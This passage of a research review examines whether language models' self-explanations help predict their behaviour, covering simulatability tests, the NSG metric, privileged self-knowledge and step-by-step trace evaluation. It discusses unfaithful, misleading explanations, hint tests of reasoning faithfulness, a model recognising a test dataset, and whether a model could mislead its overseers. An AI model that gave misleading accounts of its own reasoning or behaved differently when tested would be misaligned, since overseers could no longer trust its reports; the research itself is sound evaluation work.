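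The explained models had only 3 and 7 billion parameters, and explanations from such small 2023 models may have contained little insight. GPT-4 may also have already had most of the same information from the ten worked examples. So the result shows only that an explanation can look informative while adding nothing to a record of past answers, not that self-explanations are useless.

Avoiding questions with right answers was a sensible precaution. In a study by Poché and colleagues, predictors often worked out the correct label and ignored the explanations. When the researchers told them to imitate the classifier, their predictions generally got worse. Explanations helped most when the task itself was hard, such as distinguishing anger from annoyance.

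A more recent study, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), based its changed questions on real users' prompts. An AI agent found strange behaviour in responses to these prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed edit and estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. Three tools for reading the explained model's internal activity did not improve its predictions. These tools are not self-explanations, but the study's design fixes a weakness of tests that take one answer per question, where random variation in the model's answers can look like a failure of the explanation.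 The study counted an edit as changing the behaviour only if it moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points.

### People become more confident but hardly more accurate

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth gave Chen and colleagues' task to both people and models, and added the control it lacked, in which participants predict answers without seeing an explanation. The 28 human volunteers were students, most of them frequent users of language models. They worked on 50 StrategyQA items with seven follow-up questions each. In the first phase, they saw GPT-4's answer to the original question and guessed how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. In the second, they also saw GPT-4's explanation.

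Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. The two phases always ran in the same order, so practice may explain some of the extra confidence in the second, but one would expect practice to raise accuracy too.

The volunteers' written reasons suggest why the explanations helped so little. People did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the follow-up, such as which pupils qualify for free school lunches. They struggled when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't covered. Sometimes a persuasive detail misled them. In one of the cases where people abandoned a correct guess, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred that it would call police work dangerous.

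Hong and Roth also compared seven ways of writing the follow-up questions. In three of them, language models wrote the questions after seeing the original question and its yes-or-no answer. These models did not see the explanation, unlike in Chen and colleagues' test. The other four ways each make a specific kind of change to the original question. The table gives the volunteers' accuracy.

| How the question changes | Example | Without explanation | With explanation |
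|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 writes a new one | | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 writes a new one | | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.3 writes a new one | | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| An assumption is reversed | Mount Fuji, if the sea were 4,000 metres higher | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| A supporting fact is added | A pet, given that it is a wild tiger | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| A key term is replaced | "a car" becomes "a sports car" | 0.76 | 0.80 |
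| A quantity word changes | "all birds" becomes "some birds" | 0.82 | 0.84 |

How well people predicted GPT-4 depended far more on the kind of question (rows) than on the explanation (columns). On questions with a reversed assumption, people did worse than a coin flip even after reading the explanation. A single simulatability score therefore depends heavily on which questions were chosen. Chen and colleagues had already acknowledged this, writing that developers should choose the questions they care about. Some later researchers draw questions from real datasets instead of generating them.

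When models played the predictor's role, explanations raised accuracy by about 0.31 for a weaker judge, GPT-3.5-turbo, and about 0.15 for a stronger one, GPT-4.1. These gains look much larger than the human ones, but they are not comparable, because the judges could decline to predict, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to guess.

GPT-4's chains of thought raised the weaker judge's accuracy from 0.476 to 0.807 on follow-up questions that GPT-4 wrote. Most of this gain came from the judge answering more often, on 91% of questions instead of 57%. When it answered, its accuracy rose only from 0.843 to 0.882. If it had flipped a coin whenever it declined, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 0.69 to 0.85, which halves the gain. The same correction halves the stronger judge's gain on these questions, from 0.15 to about 0.07. A gain of 0.07 is still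 larger than people's, so some of the difference between people and models is probably real.

Explanations also helped people and judges on different kinds of questions. People gained most on questions with added facts, where the stronger judge gained little because it already predicted the answers well. On the items both answered, people and the judge made the same yes-or-no prediction about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. This is much less encouraging than the agreement Chen and colleagues reported for GPT-4. One likely reason is that Chen's annotators could mark a question as unpredictable, while Hong and Roth's volunteers had to guess, which is bound to produce more disagreement.

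### Chain of thought against post-hoc explanation

For the model judges, as in 2023, chain of thought had no advantage over post-hoc explanations, which did better by about 0.01 on average. Hong and Roth's follow-up paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), found the opposite. It used 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages, with GPT-5-mini predicting the answers of three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Chains of thought increased exact matches by 18 to 24 percentage points, and post-hoc explanations by 3 to 4. A fixed template that quoted the passage's most influential sentence increased them by 10 to 17 points, but the gain fell to about 2 when a language model rewrote this kind of evidence in fluent prose.

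The choice of questions probably explains the reversal. Both questions in a pair are about the same passage, so reasoning about the first can reveal the answer to the second. In one pair, the second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The chain of thought for the first question already included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and the predictor correctly switched from a made-up date to "no answer". Much of the useful information in the chains of thought is about the passage rather than the model. When the researchers used Llama-3's chains of thought to predict the other two models' answers, the average gain was 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for predicting Llama-3's own, so about three quarters of the benefit carried over to models that had not written the explanations.

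### Summaries and medical advice

All of these tests need a short answer that a predictor can get exactly right. They don't suit summaries, because even a perfect account of how a model summarises the news would not let anyone predict the wording of a particular summary. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore ask whether the explanation narrows down the possible outputs.

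They break the explanation e into atomic units a, each a single piece of information that the model treats as important. A new input x′ counts as predictable only if every unit appears in it. The reader then expects every unit to appear in the new output M(x′) too, and precision is the share that do:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|\{a\in e : a\in M(x')\}|}{|\{a\in e\}|}$$

Suppose a model explains that its summary should cover the key event, its cause and a quotation. A new article about an Olympic opening ceremony contains all three, but the model's summary leaves out the quotation, so precision for that article is 2/3.

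Medical advice needs an extra step, because the symptoms in a patient's question don't match the recommendations one to one. GPT-4 Turbo sorted the units into patient details and suggested actions. A new question was predictable if it contained all the patient details, and precision was the share of suggested actions that the model repeated in its answer.

Student annotators scored GPT-4 Turbo's explanations on 15 inputs for each task and explanation type, with three new inputs for each:

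| Task | Precision, chain of thought | Precision, post-hoc | Generality, chain of thought | Generality, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Medical advice | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

Some of the weakness in medicine came from how it was measured. GPT-4 Turbo split the explanations correctly 96% of the time for news but only 57% for medicine. For example, it missed details or listed "possible heat-induced asthma" as a symptom when the explanation had offered it as a cause. It also had trouble writing new patients who matched all the details, so only 52 of 90 medical questions were usable, compared with 74 of 76 news articles.

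Limpijankit and colleagues nevertheless attribute the low precision to the model not following its own explanations. As a check, they gave the model the original explanation while it answered the new questions, and precision rose to 1.00. This shows that the scoring can identify an answer that follows the explanation, but not that the model should have followed it. In the paper's example, a patient has chest pain during exercise. If the patient adds that they recently started a high-caffeine supplement, good advice changes from warming up properly to stopping the supplement. A new patient can match every detail in the old explanation and still mention something that calls for different treatment, and the formula would count the better advice as a failure.

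The news scores may be too high for a different reason. The prompt told the model to keep its explanations abstract and penalised specific ones, so they can easily fit many articles. Almost any competent summary mentions the key event, whatever the explanation was, and the study did not measure how well readers could predict the model's answers without explanations.

A larger run used GPT-4 Turbo as the annotator and covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. Precision ranged from 0.66 to 0.93 on news and from 0.46 to 0.66 on medicine. For all three models, chain of thought was more precise on news, and post-hoc explanation was more precise on medicine. The news result reverses the order the students found for GPT-4 Turbo, so we can't tell from these data which type of explanation is better for summaries.

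## How much the explanation adds to the prediction

Suppose a predictor gets 85% of a model's answers right after reading its explanations. That is impressive if it would otherwise have got 50% right, but much less so if it would have got 78%. Mayne and colleagues therefore score explanations by how much they improve prediction, as a share of the improvement that was possible. They call this Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

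$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

The two terms are the predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 0.78 to 0.85, the gain is 0.07 out of a possible 0.22, so NSG is 0.32. A score of 1 means every prediction was correct with the explanations, 0 means they made no difference to accuracy, and a negative score means the predictor did better without them.

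The division adjusts for some models being easier to predict than others, but it makes the score unstable when a model is very easy to predict. If accuracy rises from 0.95 to 0.96, NSG is 0.01/0.05, or 0.20. An error of 0.01 in the higher accuracy would change the score to 0 or 0.40. In the main experiment, accuracy without explanations was between 0.64 and 0.75, so the same error would change NSG by only 0.03 or 0.04.

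The division also affects how models compare. Explanations from Claude Opus 4.5 and from the much smaller Qwen 3 4B both raised accuracy by about 7.4 points. After the division, Claude scored 28.4% and Qwen 24.2%, because Claude's answers were easier to predict without the explanations and left less room for improvement.

### How the test works

The questions come from seven datasets, and each has two possible answers. Six of the datasets describe a person by 8 to 13 features. The model must say whether the person has heart disease or diabetes, will have a recurrence of breast cancer, will soon leave their job, earns more than $50,000, or took up a bank's savings offer. The seventh, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas about driverless cars. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset:

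1. They sorted numbers into ranges, such as ages 40 to 50, and turned each record into a short description.
2. They paired each record with others in the same dataset that differed in at most two features, choosing these so that the correct answers were mixed.
3. The explained model answered both questions and explained its answer to the first.
4. A predictor saw the first question, the model's answer to it and the second question. It predicted the second answer once without the explanation and once with it.

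The moral dilemmas have no fixed features, so the researchers paired scenarios with the same kinds of characters but different numbers of them in each group.

The 18 explained models came from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each explanation came before or after the answer at random. The five predictors were gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The predictors' instructions described the explained model as a person, such as a doctor or an HR analyst, whose reasoning they should follow instead of their own.

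Mayne and colleagues used existing records because invented edits can produce impossible cases. When they applied an earlier method to the breast cancer data, it changed a patient's age to 30–39 but left her recorded as having reached menopause at 40 or later. Many earlier methods also changed only one thing at a time, so they couldn't test whether an explanation captures how features work together. Other edits changed the original question so much that the predictor also had to guess what the model knew, as in Chen and colleagues' example of pigs and chopsticks.

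Real records only partly solve these problems. Only five of the seven datasets contain real cases, because the employee data is synthetic and the researchers generated the moral dilemmas with a program. The two-feature limit also affects the result. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, the score fell steadily as the limit rose from one feature to three and then five.

### The vanishing signal in hint tests

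Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests gradually run out of cases as models improve and stop following the hints, and that tests that look for reasoning errors have the same weakness. They call this the vanishing signal problem and quote Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". A model that ignores hints may still give inaccurate explanations. Even a very good model should sometimes change its diagnosis when the patient's age changes, so a test that changes relevant details will always have something to measure.

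Hints still change some models' answers. In Hase and Potts (2026), *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, one set of six hints changed gpt-oss-120b's answers to two-option knowledge questions 35% of the time on average, and another set changed them 16% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues had more trouble with the larger Qwen3.5-397B, which rarely gave a consistently wrong answer to a knowledge question. But when they showed it Reddit posts about personal disputes with the user's own verdict added, they found 150 cases in which the user's verdict strongly influenced the model's. Hints may therefore remain useful for questions of judgement after they stop working on questions of fact.

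NSG has a related problem, because explanations help stronger predictors less. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were right 78% and 79% of the time without explanations, and gained about 5 points from them. The other three predictors started at 65% to 68% and gained 11 or 12. Normalising does not remove this difference, since the average accuracies imply an NSG of just under a quarter for the two stronger predictors and about a third for the others. Scores could therefore fall as predictors improve, even if explanations get no worse.

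### What the 18 models scored

Explanations improved prediction for every model. NSG ranged from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The table shows ten of the models. The last column gives the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Explained model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All predictors wrong |
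|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
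| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Larger models did not always score higher. Among the six Qwen models, the score rose with each increase in size, but the best Gemma model was the second smallest, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hase and Potts likewise found that larger models' explanations were no more faithful before special training. More reasoning before the answer raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score slightly but did not raise GPT-5.2's. Training after pretraining may matter more. Mayne and colleagues tested checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model, and found that its score stayed flat or fell during pretraining, then rose as its developers trained it to be an assistant.

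For the Qwen models, the explanations in the replies also scored higher than the raw chains of thought. The chains of thought averaged 722 words, compared with 135 for the explanations, and the prompt had not asked for them to name the important features. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* reports the opposite result for reading questions, where a chain of thought could reveal facts about the passage that both questions relied on.

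The models also rated their confidence in each answer. Explanations for high-confidence answers raised the predictors' accuracy by 11.9 points, compared with 4.5 for low-confidence answers. Higher confidence did not mean an answer was more likely to be correct. Low-confidence answers were right 68% of the time and high-confidence ones 57%, although models seldom reported low confidence.

NSG varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored 33.7% overall but −30.4% on the dilemmas, so a reader would have predicted its moral choices better without its explanations. The other Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models also had negative scores on the dilemmas. In a smaller test on questions about social stereotypes, Qwen3-32B scored 9.4% and Gemma 3 27B scored 2.9%. These results suggest that models describe their value judgements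 badly, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors predict the wrong answer after reading it. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading. The name is too strong for some of them, because the definition doesn't require that any predictor would have been right without the explanation. Hase and Potts use a stricter test, calling a chain of thought actively harmful only if the predictor is right without it and wrong with it.

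The best-known case is the car dilemma, in which GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight but swerved after the researchers swapped the men and women. The paper's main text attributes a principle of "not taking active measures" to GPT-5.2, but in the full transcripts that wording comes from Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 argued that swerving would create a new danger for people outside the car and that keeping to the current path is generally better, and both arguments applied equally after the swap.

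An example from the income data is less clear. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in an executive job earned more than $50,000, and gave her occupation as the main reason. Its explanation discussed the gender pay gap but didn't mention race or marital status. When the researchers changed the description to a black, divorced woman, the model predicted that she earned less. Changing two features at once makes the test more realistic, but it also makes failures harder to diagnose, because readers can't tell which change affected the answer.

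In the income data, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age changed. In the breast cancer data, they were 1.83 times as common when radiation treatment changed as when it did not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble putting complicated judgements into words, and are not systematically hiding prejudice. That seems a reasonable account of the average, but it doesn't rule out prejudice in individual cases like the car dilemma.

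### How much error comes from inconsistent answers

To estimate how many wrong predictions come from the explained model's own inconsistency, the researchers had two models answer every changed question many times. They then calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always predicts a model's most common answer to each question.

For Qwen3-32B, this ceiling was an NSG of 77.8%, while its explanations scored 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the ceiling was 91.0% and the explanations scored 34.9%. Even the ideal predictor would therefore be wrong about Qwen roughly 6% of the time and about Gemma roughly 3% of the time. In some of the cases where Qwen's explanations misled every predictor, Qwen probably happened to give an unusual answer.

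Most of the gap between the actual scores and a perfect one remains after this correction. Inconsistency doesn't fully excuse an explanation either, because an accurate one would say that the decision was close. Mayne and colleagues report that they never saw a model say this.

### Do models know something about themselves that others don't?

A predictor might benefit from any sensible explanation, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer to the original question. The predictors still predicted the first model's next answer. If models have privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about their own decisions that outsiders can't work out from the models' inputs and outputs, their own explanations should help more than the replacements. The table gives NSG for the best three models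 in each family.

| Family of the explained model | Own explanations | Borrowed explanations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Models' own explanations did better than borrowed ones in every family. The differences are too consistent to be chance, but they are small. Borrowed explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the score that models' own explanations did, and using a model's own explanations led to roughly 5 to 12 more correct predictions per thousand.

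In one case where it mattered which model wrote the explanation, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on her having joined the company within the last two years, while Claude's focused on her low pay for someone of her age and education. In the second question, she had a postgraduate degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors were right about each model when they read that model's explanation and wrong when they read the other model's.

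This example also suggests a simpler account than privileged access. The two models may have different general views about why people leave jobs, which they might also state in an essay on staff turnover. Knowing a model's view would help readers predict its answers even if the model had not inspected its own decision. The comparison can't rule this out, because the models that supplied the borrowed explanations were explaining their own answers and had not studied how the other model behaves.

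Mayne, Kang and colleagues acknowledge in their LessWrong summary that models may simply have learned facts about themselves during training. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) distinguishes this from full introspection, which would require the model to monitor the process that produces its decision. Access to a private chain of thought may also help, but it can't explain the whole advantage. The Gemma models, which don't write a private chain of thought, still had a small advantage, and GPT-5.2 had an advantage of 8.9 points with its reasoning turned off.

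A fairer comparison would give the outsider the same evidence about the model, as Karvonen and colleagues did with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained both models on the same 23,944 examples of how one of them responds to edited prompts, then repeated the experiment for the other. Neither model learned to predict itself better than the other model did. This is evidence against privileged access, but it comes from small models that gave yes-or-no predictions instead of explanations. Karvonen and colleagues also note that earlier comparisons using hints gave conflicting results, and that an advantage might appear only with more training data.

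Other research gives further reason for doubt. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a study of models' judgements about language, in which similarity between models largely explained the apparent advantage of self-reports. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a model that could report its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, but another model could infer the temperature equally well from the same prompt and text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets similar results as a sign that apparent introspection may be general reasoning about how such models behave.

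### From prediction to faithfulness

Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Even if this is right, an explanation can help with prediction without being faithful. For example, Claude's explanation of its own decision does not report what happened inside GPT-5.2, yet explanations borrowed from another model in this way had an NSG of 28% to 33%. On these datasets, one would expect any competent model's explanation to score about 30%, so that score is weak evidence that a model has reported its own reasoning.

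More than the remaining few points may be faithful, because models that learned from similar text may make decisions in similar ways. If two models both give great weight to chest pain, an explanation that lists chest pain as a major factor is accurate for both. But both models might instead be repeating textbook facts about heart disease and deciding in some other way, and the comparison doesn't show which is the case.

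Some of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning. When the explained model gave the same answer to both questions, predictors without an explanation wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time. With an explanation, they made this error 12% to 20% of the time. Mayne and colleagues argue that the explanations corrected a bias in the predictors. But a text that merely made the first answer seem well supported could have the same effect. A predictor that always repeated the first answer would never make this error, so its accuracy would be a useful additional baseline.

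If much of the benefit comes from knowledge that models share, explanations should help less when a model behaves unusually. Karvonen and colleagues found this when they asked Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to explain odd behaviour and mistakes in their responses to realistic prompts. They gave the explanations to five predictors, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Before special training, neither model's explanations improved the predictions. The predictors could already see the whole conversation, so the explanations had less to add, but the result still seriously qualifies the positive findings because users most need an explanation when a model does something they didn't expect.

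In one of their examples, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* and explained in its chain of thought that the show had been a big hit. But the show's position on the list mattered most. The model picked it in all 30 responses when it was first on the list, and in only 4 of 30 after the researchers moved it to the end. Many other models would probably have rated fame a sensible reason too.

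A better test would focus on behaviour specific to the explained model. Hase and Potts, who use predictive value as a training target, keep only generated questions on which the predictor's own answer differs from the explained model's. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases that the explained model gets wrong. The NSG datasets already contain many mistakes, since the models' average accuracy was between 39% and 67% on the six datasets that have correct answers. A predictor therefore can't do well just by solving the task, but it may make the same mistakes as the explained model.

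Even with these weaknesses, NSG is useful for finding failures. A clearly negative score, like Gemma 3 12B's on the moral dilemmas, means the explanations made predictions worse, whatever the reason. A positive score shows the explanations are useful to this kind of reader, but it is not enough evidence to treat them as accurate accounts of how the model decided.

### Limits of the test

The main experiment covers only questions with two possible answers. Mayne and colleagues say extending NSG to free text is an unsolved problem, and Limpijankit and colleagues' difficulties with summaries and medical advice support this. Two-option answers also hide uncertainty. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing "arbitrarily only to fulfill the requirement to choose". This may have been accurate, but a test that collects one answer per question can't confirm it.

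Scores also depend on who makes the prediction and what information they already have. The five predictors ranked the explained models in mostly the same order, but all five were language models, so the results don't show how much the explanations would help people. In another test, the researchers compared predictors given the model's first answer and explanation with predictors given neither. Qwen 3 0.6B then had the highest score in its family instead of the lowest. It chose the same option almost every time, so its first answer alone was very useful for predicting the next.

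NSG is an average, and a hospital or bank may care more about the worst cases. A model could score well overall and still give misleading explanations for a small group of patients or applicants. The datasets also gave the models no clear reason to conceal how they made their decisions. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether a high score in this setting would carry over to a model trying to mislead its overseers. Such a model might also behave differently if it recognised the test. The researchers found strong awareness of an artificial situation in only six of more than 145,000 explanations. In four of those, Gemini 3 Pro had recognised the diabetes dataset.

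## Tracing each conclusion to earlier steps in the text

Prediction tests can show whether reading an explanation as a whole helps people predict a model's answers, but not whether they can tell where a particular conclusion came from. Someone checking a dose calculation or a tax bill needs to follow each number back to its source. To measure how well a reasoning trace allows this, researchers turn the trace into a graph.

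### From a list of steps to a graph

Suppose a shop sells pens at £2 each and takes 10% off orders over £50. A customer wants thirty pens, and a model works out the price:

1. Thirty pens at £2 each cost £60.
2. That exceeds £50, so a 10% discount applies.
3. The discount is £6.
4. The total is £54.

A person or a second model builds the graph by splitting the trace into steps and linking each step to its premises. A checker then reads each step next to its premises and decides whether they support it. Steps 1 and 2 also rest on facts in the question, but the scores below count only links between steps. The table compares the correct links with those of a careless marker.

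| Step | Correct premises | Marker's premises |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 |

Precision is the share of the marker's links that are correct. The marker gave four links and three are correct, so precision is 0.75. Recall is the share of all the correct links that the marker found. It found three of the five, so recall is 0.60.

Low recall does more harm than low precision. The marker's one wrong link, from step 4 to step 2, only gives the checker an extra sentence to read. But a checker who sees only step 2 can't confirm the £6, because they know the discount is 10% without knowing what it is 10% of.

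In the graph, an unsupported step is one whose premises don't justify it. If the model had written "Delivery brings the total to £58", the checker would find no source for the extra £4 in the question or the earlier steps. The step "Thirty pens is two and a half dozen" is unused. It is true, but no later step links back to it, so it isn't part of the written argument for £54.

The scores also depend on where one step ends and the next begins. If the model had written steps 1 and 2 as a single sentence, all of the marker's remaining links would be correct, and precision and recall would both be 1. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of the field, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) note that many methods split a trace at sentence ends or blank lines. Models format their reasoning differently depending on their training data, so the size of a "step" varies from model to model.

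### Four ways a step can fail

Lee and Hockenmaier sort the field's many overlapping criteria into four groups:

| Criterion | What a good step does | A failure in the pen example |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Agrees with the facts in the question | "Each pen costs £3" |
| Validity | Contains no error of logic or arithmetic | "10% of £60 is £5" |
| Coherence | Uses only what the reader already has | Jumping from step 2 to "The total is £54" |
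| Utility | Helps to reach the correct answer | "Thirty pens is two and a half dozen" |

Coherence is the criterion closest to traceability. The jump from step 2 to £54 is valid, because a reader can work out what is missing, but the text doesn't show how the model reached £54. How much a writer may skip is subjective. Lee and Hockenmaier cite the statement "A part of something is present in that something", which one team of annotators marked as a necessary step and another team did not.

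A trace often meets one of these criteria and fails another. In ProcessBench, a collection of solutions with human judgements of each step, the share of correct answers that came with invalid reasoning reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems. Lee and Hockenmaier report that automatic graders trained to recognise steps likely to lead to a right answer are much worse at spotting invalid steps than graders trained on validity. A grader of the first kind would reward steps likely to lead to a right answer, when a reader trying to follow the argument needs valid ones.

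The survey also explains why the term "faithfulness" causes so much confusion in this literature. Many papers on reasoning traces use it to mean that a step is consistent with the question and the earlier steps, which describes the text rather than how the model reached its answer.

### Early scores: similarity and contradiction

The first automatic scores did not mark premise links at all. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, offered 18 scores, many of them based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. To see whether a step h is grounded in the question, they compare its embedding with that of each sentence s in the question and keep the closest match:

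$$\text{align}(h)=\frac{1+\max_j \cos(h,s_j)}{2}$$

The cosine is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. A step whose closest sentence has a cosine of 0.8 scores 0.9, and the trace's score is the average over all its steps. Other ROSCOE scores measure repetition between steps, or use a separate model to estimate the probability that two steps contradict each other.

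Similar wording is weak evidence of support. "The discount is £6" and "The discount is £9" are about equally similar to a question about discounts. When the researchers deliberately damaged good traces, for example by repeating a step or changing a number, the best ROSCOE scores had correlations of 0.79 to 1.00 with the presence of damage. But on real model output annotated by five experts, the best correlations were between 0.54 and 0.82. Both ranges overstate typical performance, because they use the best score and the most easily detected error type for each dataset. The scores also need a new threshold for each dataset, because a cut-off that caught repeated steps in one would have flagged nearly every trace in another, including the undamaged ones.

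*ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) came closer to a graph by splitting each step into claims and treating one as the conclusion and the rest as its premises. A language model trained to recognise when one sentence follows from another estimates whether the premises entail the conclusion. Another score measures whether the conclusion contradicts the question or any earlier conclusion. This test is easy to pass. For example, an invented delivery charge would pass it in the pen example because it contradicts nothing there.

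Their method for finding unused steps relies on V-information, the quantity behind REV. They measure how much each step raises a trained model's probability for the answer a that the trace reaches:

$$\text{gain}_i=\log g[s_1,\dots,s_i](a)-\log g'[s_1,\dots,s_{i-1}](a)$$

If the third step of a trace raises the probability of its answer from 0.2 to 0.6, its gain is ln 3, or about 1.1. A remark about dozens that leaves the probability at 0.6 has a gain of zero. A trace gets the score of its worst step.

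On a harder set of deliberately damaged traces, ReCEval's correlation with invented information was 0.89, compared with 0.62 for the best ROSCOE score. It was also better at finding irrelevant sentences (0.67 against 0.54), but worse at finding steps repeated word for word. Its correlation with people's ratings of overall quality was only 0.36 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 0.22 on DROP, which has questions about paragraphs of text. Both still improved on earlier scores. Gains in probability also don't reliably identify premise links, because a fact that matters only in combination with a later one may add nothing when it first appears, and a sentence that leaks the answer will have a large gain.

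### Making the model cite its premises

In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) had the model record which earlier statements each step used as it wrote. Their format, called Natural Program, begins with a numbered list of the facts in the question. Each reasoning step then gets its own number, followed by the numbers of the statements it uses. In the pen example, the price, quantity, discount rule and question itself would be numbers 1 to 4, and the reasoning would begin "#5 (by #1 #2)", followed by the calculation of £60.

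The checker, here the same model (GPT-3.5), receives one step at a time, with only the premises that step cites. It checks each step three times and uses the majority verdict. A trace passes only if every step passes.

When GPT-3.5 checked whole traces at once, it accepted 97% of the valid ones but caught only 7% of the faulty ones, for an average accuracy of 52%. When it checked one step at a time and saw only the premises that step cited, it accepted 85% and caught 54%, for an average of 69%. The two setups also differ in other ways, including the format of the traces. In a fairer comparison, which kept the format and step-by-step checking but showed the checker every earlier statement, average accuracy fell from 69% to 57%. Hiding irrelevant text therefore seems to help, at least for a weak model that is easily distracted. The checker also needed a worked example in its prompt. Without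 one, accuracy was 53% even with only the cited premises.

The method did no better than chance on a task that involves joining the last letters of several words. Ling and colleagues suggest that each step in that task depends on all the previous ones, so few earlier steps can be hidden.

In one of their examples, the question gives March rainfall as 0.81 inches and April rainfall as 0.35 inches less. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46, but cited only the second fact. The checker rejected the step because the cited fact did not include the 0.81. A grader who checked only the answer would have given full credit, and filtering out traces like this one slightly reduced the share of correct final answers. The rejection is still right for traceability, because a reader who followed the citation would not have found the 0.81.

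Checking steps against their premises can't catch a premise the model has misunderstood. In another problem, a girl has 10 quarters and 17 pennies and receives more pennies. GPT-3.5 took "pennies" to mean an amount of money and converted the quarters into 250 pennies. Every later step followed from the one before, and the checker accepted the trace.

### Adding links to an ordinary trace

Most models don't write in a numbered format. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, therefore add the links afterwards. They define the premises P of a step s as a set of earlier steps that meets two conditions, where F is 1 if a checker can verify the step from what it has and 0 if it can't:

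$$F(s\mid P)=1,\qquad F(s\mid P\setminus\{p\})=0\ \text{ for every } p\in P$$

The premises must be enough to verify the step, and removing any one of them must make it impossible to verify. More than one set of premises can meet both conditions. In the pen example, a checker can confirm the £54 by subtracting step 3 from step 1, or by taking 10% off step 1 because of step 2. A strong enough checker could solve the whole problem from the question, and then the smallest set of premises would be empty. Anyone marking reference links therefore has to judge how the text reaches the step, not just which premises would be enough to prove it.

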